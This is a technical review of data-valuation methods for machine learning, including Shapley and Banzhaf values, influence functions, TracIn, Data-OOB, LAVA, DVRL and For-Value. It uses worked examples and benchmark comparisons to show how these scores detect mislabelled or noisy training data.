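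Suppose K = 1 and there are three training points, the nearest mislabelled and the other two correct. Then φ(3) = 1/3. Points 2 and 3 have matching labels, so φ(2) is also 1/3. For the nearest point, φ(1) = 1/3 + (0 − 1) · 1 = −2/3. A direct check gives the same answer, since adding point 1 to the empty set changes nothing and adding it to any other subset turns a correct prediction into a wrong one. The values add up to zero because the full dataset gives a wrong prediction for this record, so its utility is zero, the same as the empty set's.

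Most of the work for each validation record is sorting the n training points by distance, which takes time proportional to n log n. Because the values are linear, the analyst can then average them over the validation set. To keep the error below ε, the analyst needs only the nearest 1/ε points (or K, if that is larger), because more distant points have tiny values. Jia and colleagues ran their algorithms on up to 10 million points.

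The formula scores small subsets too low because it always divides by K. With K = 5, a subset of two correctly labelled points scores only 2/5. *A Note on "Efficient Task-Specific Data Valuation for Nearest Neighbor Algorithms"* (Wang and Jia, 2023) instead divides by the number of neighbours actually present. This version's running time is of the same order of magnitude, and it was better at finding mislabelled points on most of the paper's datasets.

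### Weighted votes and Banzhaf values

Exact calculation is harder when nearer neighbours have more weight. For regression, where the prediction is a weighted average of the neighbours' values, the earlier exact algorithm took time proportional to n^K. Lyu and Peng (2026) group all subsets whose K nearest points have the same total weight in *Exact and Certified Data Shapley for Weighted Nearest Neighbor Regression*. The predictions from these subsets share a denominator, so the algorithm can add up their errors without listing each subset. With K = 5 and 100,000 synthetic points, it took 8.5 seconds per validation record.

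These exact values also show how poorly sampling can do on large datasets. Lyu and Peng gave a random-order sampler the same computing time as their algorithm. With 10 validation points, the sampler's rank agreement with the exact values (Kendall's tau) fell from 0.93 for 150 training points to 0.34 for 100,000. The sampler therefore put about 97% of pairs in the right order in the small dataset, but only 67% in the large one, where random guessing would get 50%. Two runs of the sampler also disagreed about many of the points in the top 10%.

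Zhang and colleagues proved in 2026 that calculating exact Banzhaf values for nearest-neighbour classifiers is #P-hard in general. It is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem whose solutions are quick to check, so a fast algorithm for every case is very unlikely. Their proof starts from weighted voting, where it is hard to count the coalitions in which a given voter is decisive. A classifier that gives its neighbours unequal weights combines their labels in the same way.

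When all neighbours have equal votes, however, Zhang and colleagues calculate the exact values in time proportional to nk², where k is the number of neighbours. Their utility is 1 if the vote gives the correct label and 0 otherwise, so adding a point to a subset affects the utility only if it changes the winning label. The algorithm counts the subsets where this happens by keeping a running tally of votes. For weighted votes, the time grows with Wkn², where W is the largest total weight that k neighbours can have. This is consistent with the hardness result, because W can be very large if the weights have many digits.

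### What a stand-in model leaves out

Most projects deploy something other than a nearest-neighbour classifier, but they can still use one as a stand-in to value their data. They pass the data through a pretrained network and measure distances between the resulting embeddings, the lists of numbers the network uses to represent each input. In *Scalability vs. Utility*, Jia and colleagues found that this worked about as well as slower methods, and often better, on tasks that included finding wrong labels. The network must have been trained on other data, or the training points would already have influenced the embeddings used to value them.

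*Threshold KNN-Shapley* (2023) warns that the scores may not carry over to other kinds of model, and that they reflect the value of the embeddings, not the original data. If the network filters out a flaw in an image, such as slight blur, the flaw cannot affect the image's value. This matters less when the real model is itself a final layer on top of the same embeddings, as is now common. The paper also argues in defence of the scores that, with enough data and a suitable choice of K, a nearest-neighbour classifier approaches the best possible classifier, so its values approximate a point's worth to an ideal model.

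The stand-in can be poor on real data. Ghorbani and Zou valued the 22 UK Biobank centres for ten cancer-prediction tasks. The rankings from logistic regression and nearest neighbours had an average correlation of 0.32, and for one cancer the correlation was negative. The average was higher, about 0.52, between logistic regression and random forests, which combine many decision trees. Payments to the centres based on a stand-in could therefore be quite different from payments based on the model that earns the money, even if the stand-in is good enough to decide which records to check first.

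Zero is also an unreliable cutoff between helpful and harmful data. *On the Inflation of KNN-Shapley Value* (2024) reports that some points with positive values harm the model, so deleting only those with negative values would leave harmful data in place.

Other stand-ins stay closer to the real model. *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* describes FreeShap, which predicts labels with a regression built from the pretrained network's gradients. *On the Usage of Gaussian Process for Efficient Data Valuation* (Bénesse, Mesana and colleagues, 2025) uses a statistical model that can add a data point by updating its previous calculation. For language models tuned on preference data, *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* reconstructs the scores of combined sources from models trained on one source each, so ten sources need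 ten models instead of 1,024.

### Valuing data during a single training run

Training a large model even ten times is expensive. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* introduces In-Run Data Shapley, which calculates values during a single training run. Neural networks learn in many small steps, each of which uses a batch of training points to adjust the parameters. The method treats each step as a separate game whose players are the points in the batch. The utility of a subset is how much the loss (a measure of prediction error) on a validation record would fall if only that subset were used for the adjustment.

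For a small step, this fall is nearly the sum of separate effects, one per point. The Shapley value of a point z in that step is then simply its own effect,

η · (g_val · g_z),

where η is the learning rate, g_val is the gradient of the loss on the validation record and g_z is the gradient of the loss on z. A gradient lists how fast the loss changes with each parameter. The dot between the two gradients means multiplying matching entries and adding the results.

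Suppose a model has two parameters, η = 0.1 and the validation gradient is (1, 1). A training point with gradient (2, 1) gets a value of 0.1 × (2 × 1 + 1 × 1) = 0.3, because learning from it also improves the validation prediction. A point with gradient (−1, 0) gets −0.1. By linearity, a point's total value is the sum of its values at all the steps in which it appears.

This first-order formula ignores interactions between points, so a copy gets the same credit whether or not the original is in the batch. A second-order formula adds a term for the curvature of the loss, which lowers the value of a point when the batch contains others like it. On GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, the first-order formula usually estimated the change in loss at each step to within 10%, and the second-order formula to within 4%.

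In-Run Data Shapley measures a different quantity from ordinary Data Shapley. Its values add up to approximately the total fall in validation loss during the actual run. They apply to the model that will be deployed, and the analyst doesn't need a rule for scoring subsets too small to train on. But the method removes a point from only one step at a time and keeps the effects of all earlier steps, so it doesn't show how good the model would have been if a contributor had never taken part.

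Credit also depends on the stage of training. For a validation text about mathematics, general web pages helped at the very start, then became harmful, and finally had a value near zero.

The method needs little extra computation because there is a shortcut for the dot products. In a standard layer of a neural network, each entry in a point's gradient is one of the layer's inputs times one of the error signals at its outputs. The dot product of two points' gradients therefore equals the dot product of their inputs times the dot product of their error signals. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this replaces a sum over a million entries with two sums over 1,000. Training has already computed the inputs and error signals.

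With the small version of GPT-2, computing first-order values added very little to the normal training time, while computing second-order values roughly doubled it. The researchers then trained a model on about 10 billion tokens (words or parts of words) from the Pile, a large text collection. About 16% of the texts had negative second-order values. A new model trained without those texts reached the same test loss in about 25% fewer steps.

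The method needs the validation data before training starts, which *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) lists as one of the method's main limitations. Someone who chooses the validation set later can approximate the values from copies of the model saved at different stages of training.

The original formulas also assume plain stochastic gradient descent, but most large models are trained with optimisers such as Adam, which rescales each parameter's adjustment according to past gradients. *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method to Adam. The adapted method's values had a correlation above 0.99 with the measured effect of each point on a single Adam step, compared with 0.84 for the original formula.

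They also report correlations of only 0.06 to 0.11 between values from separate runs with the two optimisers. These are weaker evidence against the original formula, since values from separate runs can disagree even with the same optimiser. Their version kept 95% of normal training speed on the small GPT-2 and used almost no extra memory. Like the original, it measures each point's effect during one run. The near-perfect correlation does not show how well the values would predict the result of retraining without a point.

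## Scores from gradients, held-out votes and distances between datasets

Several methods score training points without averaging over many subsets. Influence functions use the gradients of one trained model to estimate how retraining without a point would change the model. Other methods score a point by whether models trained without it predict its label, how far it lies from trusted data, or whether a second network would select it for training. All these methods are usually much faster than Data Shapley. But most of them measure something other than a point's contribution to the model, so a score that helps find wrong labels may be useless for setting payments.

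### Influence functions

An influence function estimates how the loss on validation data would change if one training point were given slightly more or less weight. The technique comes from robust statistics. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapted it to modern machine learning and demonstrated uses that included finding errors in datasets. The calculation needs a trained model, the training data and a validation set.

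Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, derive the formula in two steps. Training chooses the parameters that minimise the average loss over n points. Removing a point z shifts that minimum, and the parameters change by about

(1/n) · H⁻¹ g_z.

Here g_z is the gradient of the loss on z, and H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the training loss curves in each direction. In a direction where the loss curves steeply, the other points hold the parameters in place and removing z moves them little. The second step multiplies this shift by g_val, the gradient of the validation loss. The value of z is then

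(1/n) · g_val · H⁻¹ g_z,

which estimates how much the validation loss would rise without the point. A positive value means that the point helps. (Papers differ on the sign. Zhu and Cangelosi define influence as the effect of giving a point more weight, so their positive scores belong to harmful points.)

Suppose a model predicts the same length of stay for every patient on a ward. Four training records give stays of 1, 1, 1 and 5 days, but the 5 is a typing error for 1. If the loss is half the squared error, the best prediction is the mean, 2 days, and H equals 1. The gradient on each record is the prediction minus the recorded stay, so it is 1 for each correct record and −3 for the wrong one. For a validation patient who stayed 1 day, g_val is also 1. Each correct record gets a value of 0.25, and the wrong one gets −0.75. The wrong record has a negative value because it pulls the prediction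 away from the validation patient's stay, so its gradient has the opposite sign to g_val.

Retraining without the wrong record would reduce the validation loss from 0.5 to zero, so the estimate has the right sign but is too large. Because the formula uses the loss instead of accuracy, fewer points get a value of exactly zero than under ordinary leave-one-out.

The four values in the example add up to zero because the gradients of the training points cancel out at the minimum of the average training loss, and so do their influence values. The values can still rank records for checking, but nobody could divide revenue in proportion to values that add up to zero.

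The Hessian, H, is the main computational problem. For a model with a million parameters it has a trillion entries, or about 4 terabytes at four bytes each. Koh and Liang's method needs only products of H with a vector, so it never stores the full matrix. The analyst calculates H⁻¹ g_val once, then takes its dot product with the gradient of each training point.

Zhu and Cangelosi compare two ways to approximate H⁻¹ g_val. LiSSA is iterative. To calculate v/A for ordinary numbers, it starts with r = v, repeatedly replaces r with v + (1 − αA)r for a small step size α, and finally multiplies r by α. With A = 2, v = 1 and α = 0.25, r goes from 1 to 1.5 to 1.75 and approaches 2, so the answer approaches 1/2. For a neural network this can take thousands of rounds, each requiring at least as much computation as a gradient. EK-FAC approximates the curvature of each layer with two much smaller matrices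 that a computer can invert directly.

The derivation assumes that training has reached a unique minimum, where the loss curves upwards in every direction, but neural networks rarely satisfy this. Engineers often stop training early, and the loss may be flat or curve downwards in some directions, so that H has no inverse or gives misleading signs. The usual remedy is to replace H with the Gauss-Newton Hessian, an approximation that has no downward curvature, and add a small constant to its diagonal (damping). This stabilises the calculation, but the result depends on the constant and estimates the effect of retraining less directly. Koh and Liang acknowledge that the theory does not hold for such models but argue that the approximations are still informative. Zhu and Cangelosi cite later studies in which influence estimates for neural networks differed from the results of retraining.

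Influence functions can also miss points that the model fits perfectly. *Integrated Influence* (Yang, Gu and Sun, 2025) gives the example of a curve that passes exactly through a training point A. Retraining without A leaves the curve unchanged, so A has no influence on the prediction for a nearby point B, even though A and its two neighbours together determine the curve there. With squared error, a point's influence is proportional to the gap between its label and the model's prediction, so a point fitted exactly has no influence. A large network can memorise wrong labels, so a fully memorised error may look neutral. The paper's alternative starts from uninformative labels, moves them gradually to the recorded ones, and adds up each point's influence along the way.

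### A point's effect on its own loss

Self-influence measures how much the model's loss on a training point depends on having trained on that point. It needs no validation set. The formula replaces the validation gradient with the point's own gradient:

g_z · H⁻¹ g_z.

Apart from the factor 1/n, this estimates how much the loss on z would rise if z were removed. It is never negative when the training loss curves upwards in every direction, and here a high score is suspicious. In the hospital example, each correct record scores 1 and the wrong record scores 9. The other records all have shorter stays, so only the wrong record moves the prediction towards 5.

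A rare correct record can score highly for the same reason. If a dataset contains one patient with an uncommon form of a disease, no other record helps the model to predict that patient's diagnosis. The rare examples that Feldman considers worth learning could therefore appear near the top of a list of suspected errors. A wrong label shared by several similar points may go undetected, because each point supports the others. Errors are also hidden here when the model has memorised the data completely, because g_z is then zero.

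### Summing gradient products over training

TracIn avoids the Hessian by following the model as it learns. Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, trace how the loss on a test point changes whenever training uses a particular example. The practical version, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes it, sums gradient products over several checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training:

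TracIn(z) = sum over checkpoints of η · (g_val · g_z).

First-order In-Run Data Shapley later used the same product, with η again the learning rate, but summed it over the training steps in which z appears. A positive total means that training on z helped.

Suppose there are three checkpoints, each with η = 0.1, and the validation example is a photograph of a dog. For a training photograph of a dog labelled "cat", the dot products of its gradient with the validation gradient are −4, −1 and 0. For a correctly labelled dog they are 3, 1 and 0. Multiplying by η and adding gives scores of −0.5 for the mislabelled photograph and 0.4 for the correct one. The mislabelled photograph gets a negative score because, early in training, learning its label makes predictions for other dogs worse. By the last checkpoint the model has memorised both labels, so that checkpoint alone would give both photographs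 a score of zero. Including earlier checkpoints, if they were saved, therefore reduces the memorisation problem.

*Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) points out that the ideal version of TracIn assumes plain gradient descent on one example at a time, which would be far too slow in practice. With larger batches, or an optimiser such as Adam, a point's gradient does not give the actual change in the parameters. *Understanding AI from the Inside* adds that using only selected checkpoints may make the estimates less accurate. Each checkpoint is also a full copy of the model, which takes a lot of storage for a large network. Garima and colleagues reduce the computation by using only some of the layers. Like first-order In-Run Data Shapley, TracIn gives full credit to copied data.

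### Sharp minima in the validation loss

Much of the work on influence functions has tried to estimate the change in the parameters more accurately. Ye, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Influence Functions with Flat Validation Minima*, argue that the larger problem is estimating how that change affects the validation loss.

The hospital example shows how this step can fail. Removing the wrong record changes the prediction from 2 days to 1, a change of exactly −1. Multiplying this by the validation gradient of 1 gives an estimated change in loss of −1, but the true change is −0.5 because the straight-line estimate ignores the curve of the validation loss. A more sharply curved loss would make the error larger, even with a perfect estimate of the change in the parameters.

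Ye and colleagues trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10N, a set of small photographs with real annotation errors. Throughout training, they tested how well influence scores separated wrong labels from correct ones. The separation closely tracked the model's validation accuracy and worsened as the model fitted the noisy labels. This happened with both LiSSA, which uses the Hessian, and TracIn, which doesn't.

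They also prove a limit on how often an influence estimate has the wrong sign. Provided that the estimates for helpful points and for harmful points each have the right sign on average, the chance of an error is at most

exp(−2μ²/R²).

R is the highest validation loss the model could reach if its parameters moved by up to a fixed distance, and μ is the smallest average size of the estimates in either group. With μ = 1, the limit is about 14% when R = 1 and 61% when R = 2. A sharp minimum makes R larger and the guarantee weaker, but this is only an upper limit, so a large R does not show that more errors occur.

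Moving the model to a flatter minimum is not enough, because the gradients there are close to zero and the usual influence estimates shrink with them. Ye and colleagues therefore changed the formula too. They tune the trained model on the validation set, using a method that looks for flat minima, and then score each training point as

g_z · H_val⁻¹ g_z,

where H_val is the Hessian of the validation loss. This looks like self-influence, but the model has now adapted to trusted labels. It fits wrong labels poorly, so they produce large gradients and high scores. In practice, the researchers approximate the Hessian with a single number for each parameter.

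The score is better supported than the explanation for why it works. A version that tuned the model on the validation set without looking for a flat minimum found wrong labels in CIFAR-10N almost as well. Memorisation is a simpler explanation for much of the pattern. A model that has fitted noisy labels gives them small gradients, and tuning it on clean data may partly reverse this. The score is also never negative, so it cannot show whether a point helps or harms the model. A correct record unlike anything in the validation set could also get a high score.

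### Votes from models that did not see the point

Data-OOB checks whether models trained without a point predict its recorded label. Kwon and Zou (2023) designed it for bagging, which trains many models on random resamples of the data and combines their predictions. The best-known example is the random forest. Each resample draws n points with replacement from the n training points, so some points appear several times and about 37% do not appear at all. The missing points are "out of bag" for the model trained on that resample.

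For classification, the value of a point is

(number of models that missed the point and predict its recorded label) / (number of models that missed the point).

Suppose a forest has ten trees and a patient's recorded label is "disease". Four of the trees were trained on resamples that don't include the record, and only one of those four predicts "disease", so the record's value is 1/4. The other six trees don't count because they may have memorised the label. Kwon and Zou used 800 trees, so about 294 would vote on each record. For regression, they use the average negative squared error instead of counting correct predictions.

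A wrong label usually gets a low value because trees trained on similar, correctly labelled records predict the true label. The method doesn't require a validation set, which helps when trusted labels are scarce. The calculation is also fast. Kwon and Zou valued a million points with 100 input variables in under 2.25 hours on one processor, including the time to train the forest.

The same calculation gives low values to correct records that are hard to predict. Suppose 70% of patients with a certain set of symptoms are healthy and 30% have the disease. If most trees predict "healthy" for this group, a correct diagnosis of disease gets a value near zero, as a typing error would. Adding more trees makes that value more precise but doesn't help distinguish the diagnosis from the error. The only example of a rare condition can also get a low value, because the trees trained without it have seen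 nothing similar.

Duplicates cause the opposite problem. If the record with a value of 1/4 has one exact copy, about 63% of the trees that missed the original will have trained on the copy. If all those trees predict its label and a quarter of the others do too, the value rises from 0.25 to about 0.72. Kwon and Zou acknowledge that harmful points can get high values in this way and suggest removing duplicates first. Removing duplicates won't help if annotators have made the same mistake on many records that are similar but not identical.

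Data-OOB also does not measure how much a point improves a model. A record that is easy to predict can have a value of 1 even if thousands of others make it unnecessary. Because Data-OOB uses no validation set, it cannot show whether the data suit the people the model will serve. Records from one hospital may be perfectly consistent with each other but still represent patients elsewhere poorly.

The method is hard to apply to boosting, another popular way to combine trees. Each new tree in boosting predicts the errors left by the earlier ones, so its output is not an independent vote on the label.

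### Distance from trusted data

*LAVA* (Just, Kang and colleagues, 2023) values training data independently of the learning algorithm, so that buyers can decide which data to acquire before they know what model they will train. It uses a training set, a validation set and a network that turns each input into an embedding.

The method uses the optimal-transport distance between the two datasets, also known as the Wasserstein distance. If every training point is a pile of sand and every validation point is a hole, the distance is the lowest total cost of moving all the sand into the holes. Moving a training point with input x_t and label y_t to a validation point with input x_v and label y_v costs

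d(x_t, x_v) + c · W(y_t, y_v)

per unit of sand. Here d is the distance between the embeddings. W is the distance between the two labels, which LAVA calculates as the transport distance between all the training inputs with the first label and all the validation inputs with the second. The constant c sets how much labels count.

A point's value measures how fast the total distance would fall if weight moved to that point from the others. Programs that solve transport problems already calculate the numbers needed for this, a dual variable f_i for each training point. The value of point i is the average f of the other training points minus f_i.

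Suppose the training set has a photograph of a cat labelled "cat", a photograph of a dog labelled "dog" and a copy of the dog photograph labelled "cat". The validation set contains the same two photographs, correctly labelled, and is half cats and half dogs. Let the two photographs be 4 units apart, the two labels 4 units apart, and c = 1. The first two training points each match a validation point, so they move a distance of 0. The mislabelled dog moves a distance of 4 to either validation point, because either the photograph or the label differs. The dual variables are 0, 0 and 4, so the correctly labelled points get a value of 2 each and the mislabelled dog gets −4.

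The cost function determines which errors LAVA can detect. If c = 0, labels have no effect, and the two dogs get the same value. Even with a positive c, a wrong label adds little to the cost when the two classes look alike. Just and colleagues mixed images from one class into another and found deer among trucks much more easily than cats among dogs. Noise in an input adds directly to d, so its effect isn't limited by how alike the classes look.

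This may explain why Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenDataVal*, found LAVA strong on noisy inputs but weak on wrong labels. They suggest that its default cost function is responsible. Zhu, Prashant and colleagues (2025), in *KAIROS*, give a general reason. The distances between inputs with many dimensions can outweigh the effect of a changed label. Label errors also distort the measure itself, because W depends on the recorded training labels. If many images labelled "cat" show other animals, the training class "cat" moves closer to those animals' classes in the validation set.

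Just and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions about how smoothly the model and the labels vary, the validation loss is at most the sum of the training loss, a multiple of the transport distance and a remainder. The remainder is small if similar inputs in the two datasets nearly always have the same label. This condition is reasonable for clean data but less so as the number of wrong labels grows, which is when people most need the values.

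LAVA's scores are also not always unique. Suppose the validation set in the example has one cat for every two dogs instead of equal numbers. The previous dual variables, 0, 0 and 4, still solve the problem, but so do 8, 0 and 4. With the second solution, the correctly labelled cat gets −6 and the mislabelled dog gets zero. Both solutions have the same minimum transport cost, but the first ranks the mislabelled dog as the worst point and the second ranks the correctly labelled cat as the worst.

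To save time, LAVA solves a slightly altered problem that spreads each training point's weight over more validation points. Just and colleagues prove that the differences between values in the original problem can be recovered from this solution. Zhu and colleagues object that the original problem's dual variables need not be unique, and that the altered problem adds a bias. In their test, only 60 of LAVA's 100 highest-valued points were also in the top 100 from an exact leave-one-out calculation. They instead score each input by its average similarity to the validation points minus its average similarity to the other training points, and assess its label separately with a classifier trained on the validation set.

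LAVA also involves some training. In the main experiments, Just and colleagues trained a neural network on 10,000 validation images to produce the embeddings. As with nearest-neighbour values, a flaw that the embedding filters out cannot affect the score. The researchers also warn that an attacker might disguise harmful data by making it resemble clean data.

### A network that learns which points to select

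Data Valuation using Reinforcement Learning (DVRL) trains one network to choose data for another. Yoon, Arık and Pfister (2019), in *Data Valuation using Reinforcement Learning*, call the first network the data value estimator and the second the predictor. The estimator takes a training point's input and label and gives a probability between 0 and 1 that the predictor should train on it. That probability is the point's value. Training repeats five steps:

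1. The estimator gives a probability to every point in a batch.
2. A random draw selects or rejects each point according to its probability.
3. The predictor trains on the selected points.
4. The program compares the predictor's validation loss with a moving average of recent losses.
5. If the loss is below the average, the estimator's parameters change to make the same selections more likely. If it is above, they change to make those selections less likely.

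The last step uses the update

φ ← φ − β · (L_val − δ) · ∇ log π(s),

where φ stands for the estimator's parameters, β is its learning rate, L_val is the validation loss, δ is the moving average, and π(s) is the probability of the selection s. The update needs only the value of the loss and not its gradient, so the reward can be almost any measure of performance, including accuracy.

Suppose a batch has one correct and one mislabelled record, each selected with a probability of one half. The validation loss is 0.2 if the predictor trains on the correct record alone, 0.4 with both, 0.5 with neither and 0.7 with the mislabelled record alone. The average loss is 0.55 when the mislabelled record is selected and 0.35 when it isn't, so its selection probability falls over many draws. For the correct record the averages are 0.3 and 0.6, so its probability rises.

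If the predictor starts afresh each time and all the probabilities are still one half, this is the comparison that Wang and Jia use to estimate Banzhaf values. But as the probabilities change, the estimator compares a point mainly with data that already has high probabilities, and the final probability is no longer an average contribution over a fixed set of subsets. A point with a final probability of 0.9 is not worth three times as much as one with 0.3, so these probabilities are a poor basis for dividing money.

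Since the estimator learns from both inputs and labels, it can recognise a pattern such as "looks like a dog, labelled cat" and score new records without more training. It might also learn to reject an unusual but correct type of record, particularly if the validation set has few examples of it. In the experiments, the estimator received only one number as a reward for each selection from 2,000 points, so it needed many rounds to learn which choices mattered.

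DVRL depends heavily on the validation set, which should have clean labels and come from the population the model will serve. Yoon and colleagues found that 100 to 400 validation records gave reasonable results on three datasets, and that 10 were enough on one of them. For 50,000 images, DVRL took less than 12 hours on one processor, including almost 4 hours to train an ordinary model first.

### Forward passes through language models

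*For-Value* (Deng, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) scores data for fine-tuning language models and vision-language models, which read both images and text. It uses only a forward pass, the calculation a model performs to make a prediction, and doesn't compute gradients across the network. Its inputs are a pretrained model, the training examples and one or more valuation examples that represent the target task.

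At each position in an answer, the model produces a hidden state h, a list of numbers that represents the text so far, and a probability for every possible next token. The prediction error e is a list with an entry for each token. The entry is 1 minus the model's probability for the correct token, and 0 minus its probability for every other token. The score of a training example for a valuation example is

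sum over all pairs of positions of (e_val · e_train) × (h_val · h_train).

This equals the dot product of the two examples' gradients in the model's last layer, by the same shortcut that In-Run Data Shapley uses. For-Value is therefore close to TracIn computed on one layer at a single checkpoint, taken before fine-tuning.

Suppose the only answers are "cat" and "dog". The valuation example is a photograph of a cat, and the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.6, so its error is (0.4, −0.4). For a similar training photograph, the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.7. If the label is "cat", the error is (0.3, −0.3) and the product of the errors is 0.24. If the label is wrongly "dog", the error is (−0.7, 0.7) and the product is −0.56. With a hidden-state product of 2, the scores are 0.48 for the "cat" label and −1.12 for the "dog" label. The wrong label gets a negative score because learning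 it would push the model towards "dog" on similar photographs.

The scores depend on the choice of valuation examples. A photograph of a dog labelled "cat" can get a positive score from a valuation photograph of a cat, since both labels push the model towards the word "cat". A valuation set that also includes dogs is more likely to expose the mislabelling. The method also gives little weight to anything the model already predicts confidently, because the prediction errors are close to zero. Long answers can get larger scores than short ones, since the formula sums over positions without dividing by length.

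Deng and colleagues save time by comparing errors only for tokens that appear in the current batch, often fewer than 2,000, instead of the model's whole vocabulary. Scoring took at most a few hundred seconds for models with up to 72 billion parameters. The most accurate of the gradient-based methods they compared needed an estimated six hours for a model with 32 billion parameters. They report that influence-based scores varied considerably between checkpoints, and that validation loss did not predict which checkpoint would give the best scores.

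For-Value scores every example at the start, which avoids having to choose a checkpoint, but Deng and colleagues acknowledge that an example's value may change during training. An example that teaches the model something new at first may be redundant later. Their derivation also assumes that the hidden states can change without constraints from the rest of the network. They consider this assumption reasonable for fine-tuning a large pretrained model, but say it may not hold for selecting pretraining data.

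## Finding mislabelled and noisy points with the scores

To find wrong labels, an analyst sorts the training points by score and has someone check them, starting with the most suspicious. These are the points with the lowest scores for most methods, but the highest for self-influence and for the variant that Ye and colleagues tune on trusted data. The checker goes back to the patient's file or the photograph to decide whether the label is wrong.

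### Where to stop checking

Someone who checks records by hand can stop when the budget runs out, but an automatic procedure needs a cut-off. One option is to flag a fixed percentage of the points, such as the lowest-scoring tenth, which works best if the analyst has a rough idea of how many labels are wrong. Another is k-means clustering, which splits the scores into two groups so that each score is as close as possible to its group's average. The analyst then flags the group with the lower average. With clustering, the analyst doesn't have to guess the error rate, but the method produces two groups even if every label is correct.

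Flagging more of the lowest-scoring records raises recall but usually lowers precision. Suppose 100 of 1,000 records have wrong labels, and the 50 lowest-scoring records contain 40 of them, the lowest 100 contain 65, the lowest 200 contain 85 and the lowest 500 contain 97.

| Records flagged | Precision | Recall | F1-score | F1-score for random flagging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 80% | 40% | 0.53 | 0.07 |
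| 100 | 65% | 65% | 0.65 | 0.10 |
| 200 | 43% | 85% | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| 500 | 19% | 97% | 0.32 | 0.17 |

Flagging 100 records gives the best F1-score here, but that score weights precision and recall equally, and a project may care more about one of them. A hospital that could harm patients by missing an error might check 200 records instead of 100 to find 20 more wrong labels. A team that deletes flagged records without checking them might stop at 50, where it would lose only 10 correct ones.

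The last column gives the expected F1-score from picking the same number of records at random. It rises from 0.07 to 0.17 only because more records are flagged. An F1-score therefore means little without the random score under the same rule, and scores from tests with different cut-offs are not comparable.

### The first tests of Data Shapley

In 2019 Ghorbani and Zou tested Data Shapley on three datasets in which they had deliberately mislabelled some points: 20% of a spam-filtering dataset, 10% of a set of flower photographs, and 10% of a set of small pictures of shirts and T-shirts. They used a different model for each dataset, from a simple probabilistic classifier for spam to a neural network for clothing. They then inspected the points from the lowest value upwards, corrected the wrong labels they found and counted how many they had fixed at each stage.

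Data Shapley needed the fewest inspections on all three datasets. Leave-one-out worked reasonably well with one of the models, but was about as slow as inspecting points in random order with the other two. These were weak baselines, so the tests showed that Data Shapley could find random errors, but not that it was the best way to find them.

In the same paper's test of feature noise on photographs of dogs and fish, the average value of the noisy images fell relative to that of the clean ones as the noise increased. However, the example images with noise levels of 0.1 and 0.3 still had positive values of about 0.0015, and only the example at 0.5 had a negative value, about −0.0012. Removing only the points with negative values would have kept the two less noisy examples.

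### Eleven methods on the same data

Jiang and colleagues ran a broader comparison in 2023 with their OpenDataVal package. They took 1,000 training points and 100 validation points from each of nine datasets, and used logistic regression for the methods that allow a choice of model. In one set of tests they changed 5%, 10%, 15% or 20% of the labels. In another they kept the labels and added random noise to the inputs of the same percentages of points. They used clustering to decide which points to flag, and repeated each test 50 times.

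| Method | Finding wrong labels | Finding noisy inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Data-OOB | much better than random | better than random |
| Data Shapley, Beta Shapley, KNN Shapley | better than random | better than random |
| DVRL | better than random | no better than random |
| LAVA | no better than random | much better than random |
| Data Banzhaf, leave-one-out, influence function, AME, volume-based Shapley | no better than random | no better than random |

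AME (average marginal effect) fits a linear model that predicts a subset's utility from the points it contains. The fitting sets most points' values to exactly zero, so most points tie in the ranking. Volume-based Shapley measures how varied the inputs are and does not use the labels, so it cannot detect wrong ones.

On MiniBooNE, a physics dataset, with 20% of the labels wrong, Data-OOB reached an F1-score of 0.65. KNN Shapley came second with 0.53, and random scores reached 0.29. Random scores should get about 0.29 if clustering flags half of the points, since precision is then 20% and recall 50%. A score of 0.65 still allows many mistakes. For example, a method that finds 80% of the wrong labels gets about 0.65 if 45% of the records it flags are in fact correctly labelled.

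Data-OOB and LAVA kept their leads when Jiang and colleagues replaced logistic regression with decision trees or support vector machines. DVRL's results varied the most, perhaps because its reinforcement learning is unstable.

LAVA's lead on noisy inputs is partly due to the kind of noise added. According to the paper's appendix, the noise had a standard deviation of two, while each input variable in the tabular datasets had a standard deviation of one beforehand. Noise this large moves a point well away from the clean data, which is what a distance between datasets measures. A realistic error, such as two swapped digits in one blood pressure reading, would change only one variable and might leave it within the normal range. Even with the large noise, LAVA's results differed a lot between datasets.

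How well any method finds wrong labels also depends on the dataset. In their own tests of Data-OOB, Kwon and Zou changed 10% of the labels in 12 datasets and used clustering to flag points. With 1,000 training points, Data-OOB had the best F1-score on eight datasets, but its scores ranged from 0.30 to 0.96. Data Shapley scored almost as well on the easiest dataset, with 0.94, and scored 0.23 on the hardest, jannis.

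The jannis dataset is probably hard because many of its labels are difficult to predict from the available inputs. With 10,000 training points, logistic regression predicts about 72.5% of the test labels correctly. Suppose Data-OOB's forest does equally well, and the analyst flags every record whose label the forest votes against. That would flag about 725 of the 1,000 wrong labels and about 2,475 of the 9,000 correct ones, for an F1-score of about 0.35, close to the 0.33 that Kwon and Zou measured. Most of the false alarms are due to this difficulty in predicting the labels, so no valuation formula is likely to remove them all.

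### Why Data Banzhaf did so badly

Data Banzhaf's developers had reported much better results than OpenDataVal did. They changed 10% of the labels in 13 datasets and flagged the lowest-valued 10% of points, so random flagging would have an F1-score of 0.10. Data Banzhaf came first on six datasets, more than any other method, but its average F1-score of 0.33 was slightly below Data Shapley's 0.35.

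The most likely reason for the difference is the number of models trained. The developers drew 100,000 subsets to value between 200 and 2,000 data points, while OpenDataVal trained 1,000 models for 1,000 data points. Suppose accuracy varies between random subsets with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, and models trained with a certain wrong label are on average 0.03 percentage points less accurate than those trained without it. With 1,000 models, the typical error in measuring that gap is about 0.13 percentage points, four times the gap. With 100,000 models, it falls to about 0.013 percentage points, less than half the gap.

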